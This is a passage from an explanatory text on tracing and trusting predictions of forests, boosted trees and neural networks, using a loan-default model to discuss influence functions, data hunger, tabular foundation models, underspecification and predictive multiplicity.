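Deeper trees put the weight on fewer training examples. If a tree is grown until every leaf holds one borrower, it predicts that an applicant will have the same outcome as the borrower in their leaf. *Why do Random Forests Work?* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2024) shows that a forest of such trees spreads its weight over more examples when the trees disagree about which one is nearest. The weight spreads further for new cases than for training cases, and further still for new cases unlike the training data, so an unusual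 applicant may get the least specific explanation.

The weights also treat the splits as fixed, although the training procedure used the outcomes to choose them. Borrower F has a weight of zero, but F's repayment may have helped to set the cut-off that put A in the applicant's leaf. If F had defaulted, the first tree might have split somewhere else and the prediction might have changed. For this reason, *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) says that trees and their sums are "not truly linear smoothers", even though their predictions can be written as weighted sums. Curth and colleagues add that the standard formulas for the influence of one observation do not apply directly. They mention one exception, a forest of totally randomised trees, which chooses its splits without using the outcomes.

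### Boosted trees

In a forest, a borrower who never shares a leaf with the applicant has no weight in the applicant's prediction, but in a boosted model such a borrower can still affect it, because each tree fits the errors of the earlier trees.

Take four borrowers, P, Q, R and S, and two trees. The model starts from the average outcome and, to keep the numbers simple, adds each tree's full correction. The first tree puts P with Q and R with S. The second puts P with R and Q with S. The model's prediction for P works out as

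¾P + ¼Q + ¼R − ¼S

where the letters stand for the outcomes. S has a negative weight without ever sharing a leaf with P. If S's outcome rises by 1, the model after the first tree predicts ½ more for R, who shares a leaf with S. R's remaining error falls by ½. The second tree averages that change with P's error, which has not changed, and so lowers the prediction for P by ¼.

Geertsema and Lu (2023), in *AXIL*, give the general rule for boosting with squared errors. If row i of a matrix K holds the weights behind borrower i's prediction, then tree t changes the matrix by

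Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ + λWₜ(I − Kₜ₋₁)

Here λ is the fraction of each tree that the model adds, Wₜ replaces every value with its leaf average, and I is the identity matrix. For the 150,000 loans, K would have 22.5 billion entries and occupy 180 gigabytes. Geertsema and Lu avoid building it by working backwards through the trees for one prediction at a time. With ten million training examples and 100 trees, they computed the exact weights for ten predictions in about two minutes.

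As with forests, the rule takes the splits as given. It doesn't cover boosting on log-odds, which lenders would normally use to predict defaults. That model starts from the log-odds of the overall default rate, which isn't a weighted sum of outcomes. Among 100 borrowers, going from one default to two raises the starting value by 0.70, while going from 50 to 51 raises it by 0.04, so a default has no fixed weight. Geertsema and Lu prove that the weights could be fixed only if later trees exactly cancelled this effect. They also prove that no such weights exist for a broad class of neural networks.

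Other methods estimate the effect of removing a borrower from the training data. *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues, 2018) presents two, based on the observation that when the data change, a tree's leaf values change smoothly, while its splits either stay the same or jump. LeafRefit keeps every split, removes the borrower and recalculates all the leaf values in order, so it can match actual retraining only when the trees would have kept their structure. LeafInfluence calculates how fast the prediction changes as the borrower's weight in training changes by a tiny amount. The result is exact for a slight reweighting, because a small enough change doesn't move the splits, but removing the borrower might move them.

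Both methods have to follow a cascade of changes. Changing one borrower alters the predictions for everyone in the same leaf, which alters the errors that the next tree fits in every leaf those people reach. Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) found in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* that LeafInfluence was slower than retraining the model. Their method, BoostIn, ignores the cascade and counts only the trees in which the borrower and the applicant share a leaf. It ran more than 10,000 times faster than LeafInfluence, but in the four-borrower example it would give S no influence on P.

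### The influence function

The best-known tool for tracing a neural network's predictions to its training examples is the influence function. It comes from robust statistics, the study of how much estimates depend on individual observations, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) derives it using only calculus.

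Let L(z, θ) be the loss, a measure of how badly a model with parameters θ predicts the outcome of borrower z. Training looks for the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss over all n borrowers, J(θ). At a minimum, no small change in any parameter lowers the average loss, so its gradient, the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter, is zero:

∇J(θ*) = 0

Now give borrower z a small extra weight ε. The minimum moves to θ(ε), where

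∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H·θ′(0) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, so θ′(0) = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*)

H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives that describes how sharply J curves in every direction. Removing the borrower corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the parameters move by about (1/n)·H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*). Multiplying by the slopes of the applicant's prediction f(x) gives the estimated change in that prediction:

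(1/n) · ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The gradient on the right measures borrower z's pull on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the parameters, which is large in directions where the loss is flat. The gradient on the left converts the change in the parameters into a change in the applicant's prediction.

For borrower 5 in the linear regression, the formula gives 0.14, far from the true leave-one-out effect of 1.76. The estimate is too low because the formula uses the curvature for all five borrowers, and most of that curvature comes from borrower 5. Removing borrower 5 reduces the sum of squared distances from the average income from 50 to 5. In linear regression, dividing by 1 − h corrects for this exactly.

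*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) applies the same correction to logistic regression, where it isn't exact but greatly improves the estimates. The correction matters most when a model has at least about as many parameters as training examples. In linear regression, the leverages always add up to the number of parameters, as the five in the table add up to 2. With 11 parameters and 150,000 borrowers, the average leverage is 0.00007, so the plain influence function would be accurate enough for nearly every borrower.

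### Three assumptions that networks break

The derivation assumes a strict minimum, a single lowest point around which the loss rises in every direction. A network's loss has many low points, and two training runs on the same data can end at different ones because they start from different random weights or process the borrowers in a different order. Retraining would therefore change the prediction somewhat even if no borrower were removed, so the leave-one-out effect is not a single number.

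The derivation also assumes that training has reached the minimum. In practice, people often stop early. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that the Hessian may then have negative eigenvalues, which means the loss curves downwards in some directions. In those directions, the inverse Hessian moves the parameters the wrong way.

Finally, the Hessian must have an inverse, and the loan network's Hessian doesn't. Each of the 128 hidden neurons can be rescaled without changing any prediction. Unless the lender adds a penalty for large weights, the loss at any minimum therefore has zero curvature in at least 128 directions, and inverting the Hessian would mean dividing by zero. One can leave these particular directions out of the calculation, because moving along them doesn't change the applicant's prediction.

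Nearly flat directions cause more trouble. If the curvature in some direction is 0.001, the inverse multiplies by 1,000, so a small error in the curvature becomes a large error in the estimate. Analysts usually replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which leaves out the terms that can make the curvature negative, and add a constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. With damping of 0.01, the multiplier for that direction falls from 1,000 to about 91, while the multiplier for a direction with a curvature of 1 hardly changes. The estimate therefore depends partly on how much damping the analyst chooses. Wang and colleagues found that low-curvature directions, which damping suppresses most, are essential for good estimates.

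### Approximations, and following the training run

The loan network's Hessian has 4,929² entries, about 24 million, and an ordinary computer can invert it. A network with a billion parameters would have 10¹⁸ entries, too many even to store. One way around this uses the series

1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …

which also works for suitably scaled matrices and never requires the whole matrix at once. For a = 0.5 the answer is 2, and ten terms give 1.998. For a = 0.01 the answer is 100, and a hundred terms give only 63. The nearly flat directions are again the difficult ones, and the method can take thousands of steps.

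Kronecker factoring simplifies the matrix instead. It ignores the links between layers and treats each layer's curvature as the product of two averages, one for the values that enter the layer and one for the signals that training sends back to its neurons. The second layer of the loan network has 4,096 weights, not counting biases, so its block of the matrix has 16.8 million entries. Factoring replaces the block with two 64 × 64 matrices, which hold 8,192 numbers in total. A refinement called EK-FAC, which re-estimates the curvature in each direction, has made influence functions feasible for language models with billions of parameters. Wang and colleagues use EK-FAC to speed up the series, so a few hundred steps are enough.

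Even with a cheap inverse, finding the most influential examples for a prediction means calculating a gradient for every training example.

The simplest approximation drops the inverse Hessian and measures gradient similarity. If the gradients for a past borrower and the applicant point the same way, training on the borrower also improves the applicant's prediction. The TracIn method, as Brophy and colleagues describe it, multiplies these similarities by the step size and adds them up over several saved points in the training run. The ideal form of TracIn assumes that training uses one borrower at a time, and it credits each borrower with the drop in the applicant's loss at the steps that used them. The credits add up exactly to the total drop. A borrower's credit doesn't measure the effect of leaving that borrower out of training. If two borrowers have identical records, both can get a lot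 of credit, yet removing one might change little because the other would still be there.

Representer points give another exact sum, but only for the last layer. If training has converged and includes a penalty on the last layer's weights, the network's output before any final conversion is a sum with one term for each training example. Each term is a coefficient times a similarity, which compares the values that the earlier layers produce for that example and for the case being predicted. The earlier layers also learned from the borrowers, but the method treats those layers as fixed, much as the forest weights treat the splits as fixed.

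A more faithful approach differentiates through the training run itself. Suppose each step moves the parameters by η times the gradient, and let δₖ be the rate at which the parameters after k steps change with borrower z's extra weight. Differentiating one step gives

δₖ₊₁ = δₖ − η[Hₖδₖ + ∇L(z, θₖ)]

where θₖ and Hₖ are the parameters and Hessian at that step. The calculation starts at δ₀ = 0 and follows the actual run, so it needs no minimum, no convergence and no inverse. If training does settle at a strict minimum, δ settles at −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*), the same answer as the influence function. The price is that one must store or replay the whole run. The result also describes a small reweighting in one particular run, so how well it predicts the effect of actual removal is a separate question. Zhu and Cangelosi describe SOURCE, a cheaper hybrid of this approach and influence functions.

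### Are trained networks kernel machines?

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, made a bolder claim. A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new case with stored training examples:

f(x) = Σ aᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b

The kernel K measures how similar two cases are, and training sets the coefficients aᵢ and the constant b. If deep networks were kernel machines, each prediction would be a sum of comparisons with training cases. Domingos concludes that this "greatly ameliorates" their lack of interpretability.

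The argument follows a single training step. Gradient descent moves the parameters by −ηΣL′ᵢ∇f(xᵢ), where L′ᵢ is the slope of borrower i's loss with respect to the prediction for that borrower. A small step therefore changes the prediction for a new applicant x by about

−η · Σ L′ᵢ · [∇f(x)·∇f(xᵢ)]

The bracket is large when the same parameters affect both predictions in the same direction. Suppose the bracket equals 3, the step size is 0.01, and the model's prediction for the borrower is 0.4 too low. If the loss is half the squared error, that borrower raises the applicant's prediction by 0.4 × 3 × 0.01 = 0.012 in that step. The final prediction is the prediction before training plus the sum of these contributions over all borrowers and all steps. Domingos uses the name "path kernel" for the sum of the brackets over the training run. Very different inputs can be similar by this measure.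 For example, the peaks of a sine wave may be far apart but have the same slopes.

The sum is sound, but several critics doubt that it makes a network a kernel machine. A kernel machine uses the same coefficients for every new case. Domingos's coefficients change with each case, as he notes, because they average the errors over the training run, weighted by similarity to that case. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence hard to interpret and observe that the proof actually yields a kernel machine at each instant of training. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, likewise describe the result as an ensemble of kernel machines with no single kernel to analyse.

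The theorem also assumes infinitely small steps. Courtois and colleagues extend it to ordinary steps with an error that grows with the square of the step size, but Bell and colleagues found that this error is significant at realistic step sizes. Bell's group removes the error by averaging the new case's gradient along each step while holding the training gradients at their values from the start of the step. For classifiers trained with the usual loss, the sum reduces to a single kernel machine with constant coefficients. The coefficients are constant because the group counts the conversion to log-probabilities as part of the model, so the loss always has the same slope and all the variation moves into the kernel. The network must also start with the same output for every input.

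Later papers cover more realistic training. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) derives versions for stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch of examples at each step, and for Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each parameter. These formulas describe the average over random batches, and their assumptions exclude ReLU networks such as the loan network. *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (2026) adds a correction for the curvature of the loss.

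Domingos also argued that the result casts doubt on the common view that deep networks discover new representations of their data, because gradient descent only selects from slopes that the architecture makes available. This argument seems weak because the kernel depends on the data and changes during training. Guo and colleagues note that the best networks clearly outperform kernel machines whose kernel stays as it was before training. The changes to the kernel contain whatever the network learns about which borrowers resemble each other, so describing the network as a kernel machine doesn't show that it learned no new representation.

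For the same reason, the formula makes predictions only modestly easier to interpret. Courtois and colleagues used the kernel to understand small networks on simple tasks, but it helped much less with a network that had to recover a shape from its outline. For the loan network, the formula splits one prediction into 150,000 contributions, each built up over thousands of steps. A lender could list the largest contributions, which might expose a bad record. But the lender couldn't explain why the network treats a particular borrower as similar to the applicant without explaining a match between two lists of 4,929 slopes, which is about as hard as explaining the network.

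## Simulations of how much data flexible models need

Tracing a prediction to past borrowers treats the lender's sample of borrowers as fixed. Another sample from the same population would have produced a somewhat different model. The difference is usually larger for a forest or a network than for a linear model, because the data determine more of a flexible model's form.

The linear loan model assumes that another thousand of monthly income adds the same number of points to everyone's score. If that is roughly right, all 150,000 borrowers help to estimate one coefficient. A deep forest doesn't assume that effects are linear or that inputs don't interact, so it has to estimate the shape of each effect from borrowers who resemble one another, and there are too few of those once the inputs are divided finely. Splitting each of the ten inputs into a low and a high half gives 1,024 groups, with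 an average of 146 borrowers and ten defaults each. Splitting each input into thirds gives 59,049 groups with an average of two or three borrowers each, most of which contain no defaults.

### Peaks around single patients

In *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*, Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) trained a random forest on 5,900 women with ovarian tumours to predict which of five tumour types each woman had. They then plotted the predicted probabilities for each type by age and level of CA125, a blood marker. Logistic regression gave probabilities that changed smoothly across the plot. The forest's probabilities peaked wherever a training patient had that tumour type. Where many such patients were close together, the peaks merged into a broad area of raised risk. Where data were sparse, an isolated patient produced a narrow peak, and new patients with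 the same tumour type were usually elsewhere on the plot.

The methods in the earlier sections explain the model as it is, including its peaks. If a new patient falls on a narrow peak, Shapley values may correctly attribute her raised risk to her age and CA125 level. But they would be explaining noise, because the peak comes from one earlier patient and a forest trained on other women would probably not have it.

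### Measuring data hunger

It is hard to study how much data a model needs using real outcomes alone, because nobody knows the patients' true risks. *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry* (van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg, 2014), the best-known study of the question, used simulated outcomes instead. The researchers started with 1,282 patients with head and neck cancer, 1,731 with traumatic brain injury and 3,181 with minor head injury, with 7 to 12 inputs per group. They copied every patient 6 to 20 times to create three artificial populations of 17,000 to 26,000.

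They compared logistic regression, single decision trees, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines, which separate cases with a boundary that can curve. Data that suit one technique would put the others at a disadvantage, so the researchers used each technique in turn to generate the outcomes. For example, they fitted a random forest to a whole population, treated its predicted probabilities as the true risks, and drew new outcomes at random from those probabilities. They then trained all five techniques on samples of increasing size, starting at 200 patients, and repeated this 100 times at each size.

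The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Optimism is the AUC on the training patients minus the AUC on patients held back for validation, so a model that scores 0.90 in training and 0.78 in validation has an optimism of 0.12. The researchers defined a technique's data hungriness as the sample size at which its optimism fell below 0.01, a limit they admit is arbitrary.

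The simulations measured sample size in events per variable, the number of patients with the outcome divided by the number of inputs. A small lender with 3,000 past borrowers and a default rate of 6.7 per cent has about 200 defaults, or 20 for each of ten inputs. The Give Me Some Credit data have about 1,000 defaults per input.

Logistic regression reached a stable AUC at roughly 20 to 50 events per variable. Random forests, neural networks and support vector machines were still unstable and highly optimistic at more than 200 events per variable. The table shows the number of events per variable at which optimism fell below 0.01. It leaves out a few logistic regression cases in which the outcomes were simulated from a tree or forest.

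| Patients | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Head and neck cancer | 55–127 | 850 if a forest supplied the truth, otherwise never |
| Traumatic brain injury | 18–23 | 163 if a forest supplied the truth, otherwise never |
| Minor head injury | 14–28 | Never |

"Never" here means not with the data available. The training half of the minor head injury population had 729 events for 12 inputs, or about 61 per variable, so we can't tell from it what happens above 200 events per variable. The finding for that range depends mostly on the cancer patients, along with a rerun of the head injury data with extra events.

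The study has other limits. It used default settings, so tree depth was not adjusted to the amount of data. Its neural networks were small, as was the default in statistical software at the time, and the results may not apply to deep ones. The patients' risks also had few curved effects for flexible techniques to detect.

Using 20 copies of each patient is an odd way to test how much data flexible models need, because nearly everyone in the validation half then has copies in the training half. A flexible model can do well by memorising individual patients. This may be why the forest reached an AUC of 0.988 on the brain injury patients when a forest had also generated the outcomes.

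Optimism is also a poor measure of whether a forest has enough data. On new patients, the forests in this study ranked risks about as well as logistic regression, so their high optimism came from their high performance on the training data. Deep trees predict the patients they were grown on almost perfectly, and each training patient is in most of the trees' samples, so a forest ranks its training patients almost perfectly even when it has plenty of data. In the simulations by Barreñada and colleagues, the median training AUC was between 0.97 and 1 in most scenarios, while the AUC on new data was typically only 0.025 below the best possible.

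The narrow peaks reduce average accuracy only slightly because few new patients fall on one, but a patient who does gets a misleading explanation. This part of a forest's opacity is fairly easy to avoid, since larger leaves flatten the peaks. Barreñada and colleagues advise against fully grown trees for estimating probabilities.

### Later simulations

Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues (2025) found less uniform results in a larger study, *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques*, which also used simulated outcomes. They took a published formula for the number of patients that logistic regression needs to reach a chosen average gap between predicted and true risk, and tested whether tree ensembles reached the same average gap with that number.

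For patients with acute coronary syndrome, described by ten inputs with roughly straight-line effects, the formula gives a sample size of 1,182 for an average error of 2 percentage points. When a boosted model generated the simulated outcomes, boosting needed about 2,000 patients to reach that error and about three and a half times the recommended number to reach an error of 1 point. Random forests never came close to either error. Even when a forest generated the outcomes, their error fell only from 6.2 to 5.2 points as the sample grew from 1,182 to 15,105 patients.

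In the heart failure data, the inputs had curved effects, so the regression needed 44 parameters for 17 inputs and the formula recommended more patients. When outcomes were simulated from a boosted model, boosting met two of its three error targets with that number of patients. Boosting therefore seems to need roughly as much data as a regression that allows for similar curves. Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues suggest adapting the formula to boosting by counting the curves and interactions that an equivalent regression would need.

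The forests' results look worse than they should, partly because the software calculated a patient's risk as the share of trees that predicted death. Only 6 per cent of the coronary patients died, so most patients got a predicted risk of exactly zero. Averaging the death rates in the leaves, as Barreñada's forests did, would probably have helped. Using a forest to generate the true risks also makes the test severe, because those risks include peaks around single patients that a smaller sample may miss.

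The tenfold figure from 2014 is therefore too high for boosting, and the amount of data forests need depends heavily on how people build them. Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues also cite a simulation with survival data in which boosting matched regression at the same sample size, while forests needed at least two to three times as much data. No formula covers every technique, so *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) proposes running a simulation for each new problem.

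Researchers often use the fewest events per input to train the models that need the most data. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 152 cancer models from 62 papers published in 2019. The median number of events per input was 8 for regression models, 3.4 for other single models such as trees and networks, and 1.7 for ensembles. An explanation of an ensemble trained on so few events may reflect chance patterns in the sample more than the disease itself.

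### More parameters than examples

An old rule for regression is to have at least ten events per variable. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* points out that the rule should count parameters rather than variables, since one curved effect can need several parameters. By this rule, the loan network, with 4,929 parameters, would need about 49,000 defaults. The deep forest, with 63,500 split points and leaf values, would need 635,000, which would require data on about 9.5 million borrowers.

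The rule doesn't work for such models. A forest of 5,000 trees has ten times as many parameters as a forest of 500, but it doesn't need more data, because the extra trees only make the average prediction more stable. The depth of the trees affects how much data the forest needs much more than their number does.

Networks can also predict well with far more parameters than examples. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues assigned random labels to 50,000 small photographs and trained networks on them, some with over a million parameters. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly but did no better than chance on new photographs. When trained on the true labels, the same kinds of network classified most new photographs correctly. A network's ability to fit random labels therefore doesn't show that it will fail on real data.

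Part of the reason is that when many parameter settings fit the training data, the training procedure favours some of them over others. Linear regression gives a simple example. Take 100 training examples and p independent, normally distributed inputs, and suppose that whenever several sets of coefficients fit equally well, training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Noise in the training outcomes then adds an average error on new cases of

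p / (99 − p) for p below 99, and 100 / (p − 101) for p above 101

in multiples of the noise variance.

| Inputs | 20 | 50 | 90 | 98 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error due to noise | 0.25 | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

With 98 inputs, the model is barely flexible enough to fit the noise, and it needs huge coefficients that nearly cancel to do so. With 1,000 inputs, there are many exact fits, and the one with the smallest coefficients overall spreads the noise thinly over all the coefficients. Researchers call it double descent when the total error on new cases falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows.

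Noise is only part of the total error. With 1,000 inputs and 100 examples, the smallest exact fit also misses about nine-tenths of the variance in the real pattern. Total error therefore falls again only if the extra inputs carry enough useful information, so a bigger model isn't always better.

Researchers disagree about whether forests show double descent, and Barreñada and colleagues cite work on both sides. *A U-turn on Double Descent* traces the second fall in error in tree ensembles to a switch from deepening the trees to adding more of them. It replaces the parameter count with an effective number of parameters, calculated from the weights that training examples have in each prediction. The error falls and rises only once when plotted against that number.

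Explaining individual predictions is still risky. A model can predict well on average while fitting every outlier exactly, so good accuracy on new cases doesn't rule out peaks around single examples.

### Pretrained models for tables

A newer kind of model does most of its learning before anyone gives it real data. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained a network called TabPFN on about 100 million artificial tables. To make each table, a program drew a random diagram of causes and effects, linked the quantities in it by small neural networks, decision trees and other functions, and passed random numbers through the diagram. It then picked some quantities as inputs and one as the outcome. The researchers hid some outcomes and trained TabPFN to predict them from the rest of the table.

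To use TabPFN, a lender supplies records of its past borrowers and new applicants, and the network returns predictions in a single pass without changing its parameters. These predictions approximate Bayesian ones, which average over the processes that might have produced the lender's table. A process gets more weight if it fits the past borrowers' records well and was common among the artificial tables. The artificial tables therefore act as the prior, the assumptions built into the model before it receives the lender's data.

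On small tables of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds per classification task and beat rival methods that had been tuned for four hours. With half the rows, it did as well as CatBoost, a leading program for boosted trees, with all of them.

Later versions of TabPFN accept much larger tables. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the developer's own report, the 2025 model had 7 million parameters for classification and a limit of 10,000 rows, while the new one has 220 million parameters and accepts a million rows. The new model ranks first on seven benchmarks, but tuned networks trained in the ordinary way still lead on the largest tables and on some predictions for new groups or later dates. *TabICLv2* (2026) describes an open model that matches an earlier TabPFN on small tables and beats it above 10,000 rows. On loan defaults, *Tabular Foundation Models for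 Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than CatBoost on 13 of 14 data sets. The advantage averaged 0.015 and tended to shrink as the data sets grew, and CatBoost did better on a set of 307,511 loans.

Medical results are less favourable to tabular foundation models. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN-2.5 with twelve conventional models on twelve tasks, using data on 788 to 139,528 patients. TabPFN-2.5 had a lower AUC than the best conventional model on ten tasks, mostly by less than 0.02. Choosing the best of twelve models after seeing the results favours the conventional models, so the two approaches may perform about equally well.

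*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) compared three pretrained models with a form of logistic regression suited to small samples. The true risks in the simulation were known, so the study could test whether the predicted probabilities were accurate, not just whether they ranked patients correctly. Across 1,000 randomly drawn designs, the pretrained models had clearly smaller errors than the regression in 25 to 38 per cent and clearly larger errors in none. Their advantage was greatest with 200 patients and an event rate of 3 per cent, or about six events.

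But pretraining did not remove the need for data. With 3,000 patients at the same event rate (about 90 events), the risks TabPFN-3.5 predicted were close to the true risks in both average and spread in at most half of the samples. The regression did no better.

### What pretraining adds to an explanation

TabPFN is pretrained, and none of its parameters came from loan data. It takes the lender's past borrowers as part of the input to every prediction, so an explanation has to cover them too. The lender can measure how much a past borrower affects an applicant's predicted risk by deleting that borrower's row and running the model again, with no retraining. At 2.8 seconds a run, testing 1,000 borrowers one at a time would take about 47 minutes.

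The artificial tables are much harder to account for. With only six defaults to learn from, the model must get most of its idea of how income affects risk from these tables. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that some developers pretrain on real tables and others only on artificial ones. For version 3.5, Prior Labs changed its artificial tables to include more inputs, more categories and more grouped data. An applicant's predicted risk could therefore change with a software update, even if the applicant and the past borrowers stayed the same. Measuring the effect of leaving out some of the artificial tables would require repeating the pretraining, which took two weeks on eight graphics processors for the 2025 model.

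Settings that developers fix can also affect a model's predictions. TabICLv2 divides its log-odds by 0.9, which makes its predictions more extreme. For example, a risk of 3 per cent becomes 2.1 per cent. In Ebrahim's simulations with 3,000 patients and a true event rate of 3 per cent, TabICLv2's predicted risks were too low by more than half a percentage point on average. At an event rate of 10 per cent, changing the divisor to 1 removed up to about half of its calibration error. On the log-odds scale, dividing by 0.9 makes every input's Shapley value one-ninth larger, so a refused applicant who saw only those values could not detect the setting.

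## Experiments that train the same kind of model again

Suppose the lender runs the same training program a second time on the same 150,000 borrowers. The linear loan model has the same eleven coefficients as before. A forest or a network usually comes out different, because its training uses random numbers. A forest draws random samples of borrowers and random subsets of inputs, while a network starts from random weights and processes the borrowers in a random order. A number called the seed determines all these random choices. Researchers can change only the seed to measure how much a model and its explanations depend on chance.

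### Many equally good models

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named the existence of many different models with about the same lowest error the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses tell very different stories about the same incident. Breiman's simplest example is a linear regression that may use only five of 30 inputs. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting equations usually have an error within 1 per cent of the best. Of Breiman's three illustrative equations, the first and third share one input, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other, and the second shares no inputs with either.

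Breiman saw the same thing in more flexible models. Removing a random 2 or 3 per cent of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on data with three inputs, starting from new random weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on new cases from the same source as the training data. They illustrate this with a standard epidemic model that has two parameters, the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the number of days D they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the first weeks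 of data determine only that difference. For example, β = 1.25 with D = 1 and β = 0.3 with D = 20 both give growth of 0.25 a day. But the first pair implies that about 2 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 53 per cent. The model is easy to understand, but the early data aren't enough to tell which pair of values is right.

### Equal on ordinary tests, different on stress tests

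D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same problem in large networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on another image collection, and trained 30 copies of it further on ImageNet. They tested the copies on the ordinary test photographs and on stress tests that resemble conditions a network might encounter in practice. Some stress tests used badly corrupted versions of the ordinary photographs, and others used ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar kinds of object in varied settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

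| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated photographs | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Photographs with altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Photographs with altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Average disagreement between two copies, ordinary photographs | 16.0% | 6.4% |
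| Average disagreement between two copies, ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

The ResNet-50 copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs also poorly predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones. On other tests, such as brightness, the copies had similar accuracy.

Disagreement between copies matters more for explanation than their accuracy does. Two ResNet-50 copies that each misclassify about 24 per cent of ordinary photographs disagree on 16 per cent. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on at least 37 per cent, so they have learned a lot in common. They are still different functions, because two networks whose parameters differ only by reordering or rescaling agree on every photograph.

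Similar differences appeared in medical networks. One set of networks predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records. To see how far the networks relied on hospital routine, D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Two networks that differed only in their seed both changed many predictions, but one was far more sensitive than the other. The decisions they flipped were mostly for different patients or different moments. Ten networks that detected diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The evidence was weaker for ten networks that classified skin conditions, where chance could explain most of the extra variation between skin types.

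Language models trained in the same way differed in how strongly they used gender stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT from scratch five times, then separately trained each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 resulting models had an accuracy between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent. The correlation between a model's association of occupations with women or men and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. This correlation was almost unrelated to accuracy, so the task did not require the stronger stereotypes.

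Linear models can have the same problem when someone has to choose among nearly identical inputs. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predicted eye pressure from genetic variants, each using a different representative from every group of highly correlated variants. The models performed about equally well on British people, but their performance varied much more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the models' performance in the two groups was only 0.135.

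### People whose prediction depends on the model

Equally accurate models can make conflicting predictions about many individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measure it in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one nearly equally accurate model reverses the prediction. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that switching to a single such model could change.

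Their small example uses the exclusive-or pattern. It has 100 people in four equal groups, defined by two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and the outcome is positive when exactly one input is 1. No linear model can classify all four groups correctly, but four linear models each misclassify just one group, a different one in each case. Any two of these models disagree about 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50 per cent. Each person is misclassified by exactly one of the four models, so the ambiguity is 100 per cent. The multiplicity arises here because a linear model is too simple for the pattern, and a model with an interaction between the inputs could classify everyone correctly and remove the conflict.

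Marx and colleagues also studied eight American data sets on whether defendants or former prisoners were arrested again or failed to appear in court. They searched all linear classifiers whose training error was within one percentage point of the lowest possible. Depending on the data set, between 4 and 53 per cent of people could receive conflicting predictions. For 5,380 people whom courts had scored with COMPAS, the ambiguity was 44 per cent and the discrepancy 17 per cent. On a related data set about violent crime, the ambiguity was 72.9 per cent for African-Americans and 37.2 per cent for white people.

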